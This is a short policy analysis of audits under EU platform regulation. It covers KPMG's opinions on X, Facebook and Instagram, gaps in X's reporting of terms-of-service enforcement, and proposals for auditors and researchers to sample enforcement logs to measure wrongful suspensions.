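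A platform can have a large gap in its reporting and still avoid a negative audit opinion on it, as X did. KPMG reports that X received no negative opinion on any individual obligation, and a negative overall opinion only because of the number of Commission investigations. But according to Trujillo and colleagues, X has sent the database only statements about illegal content since the database began, and none about breaches of its own terms. The auditors may have accepted X's interpretation of its obligations, or commented on the gap without treating it as grounds for a negative opinion. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors gave no overall opinion because so many investigations were open.

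An audit of this kind checks whether a platform has the required procedures and follows them. A platform can have a complaint form, a trained team and punctual notices, and still wrongly suspend thousands of people because its detector is inaccurate. The auditors already examine internal records, so they would be well placed to look for such errors by drawing their own sample of suspensions from the platform's log.

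Outside researchers have had less access. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data, such as the number of likes and reposts. The auditors gave no negative opinions on researcher access that year, but KPMG notes that their testing was limited and that investigations were still under way.

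Public data doesn't show which accounts a platform has flagged, so researchers would also need access to its enforcement log. The platform could draw a random sample from the log, including cases without a statement of reasons, and let researchers examine the evidence in a secure setting. Researchers could then publish the error rate and its margin of error without revealing the signals used to flag any particular account.
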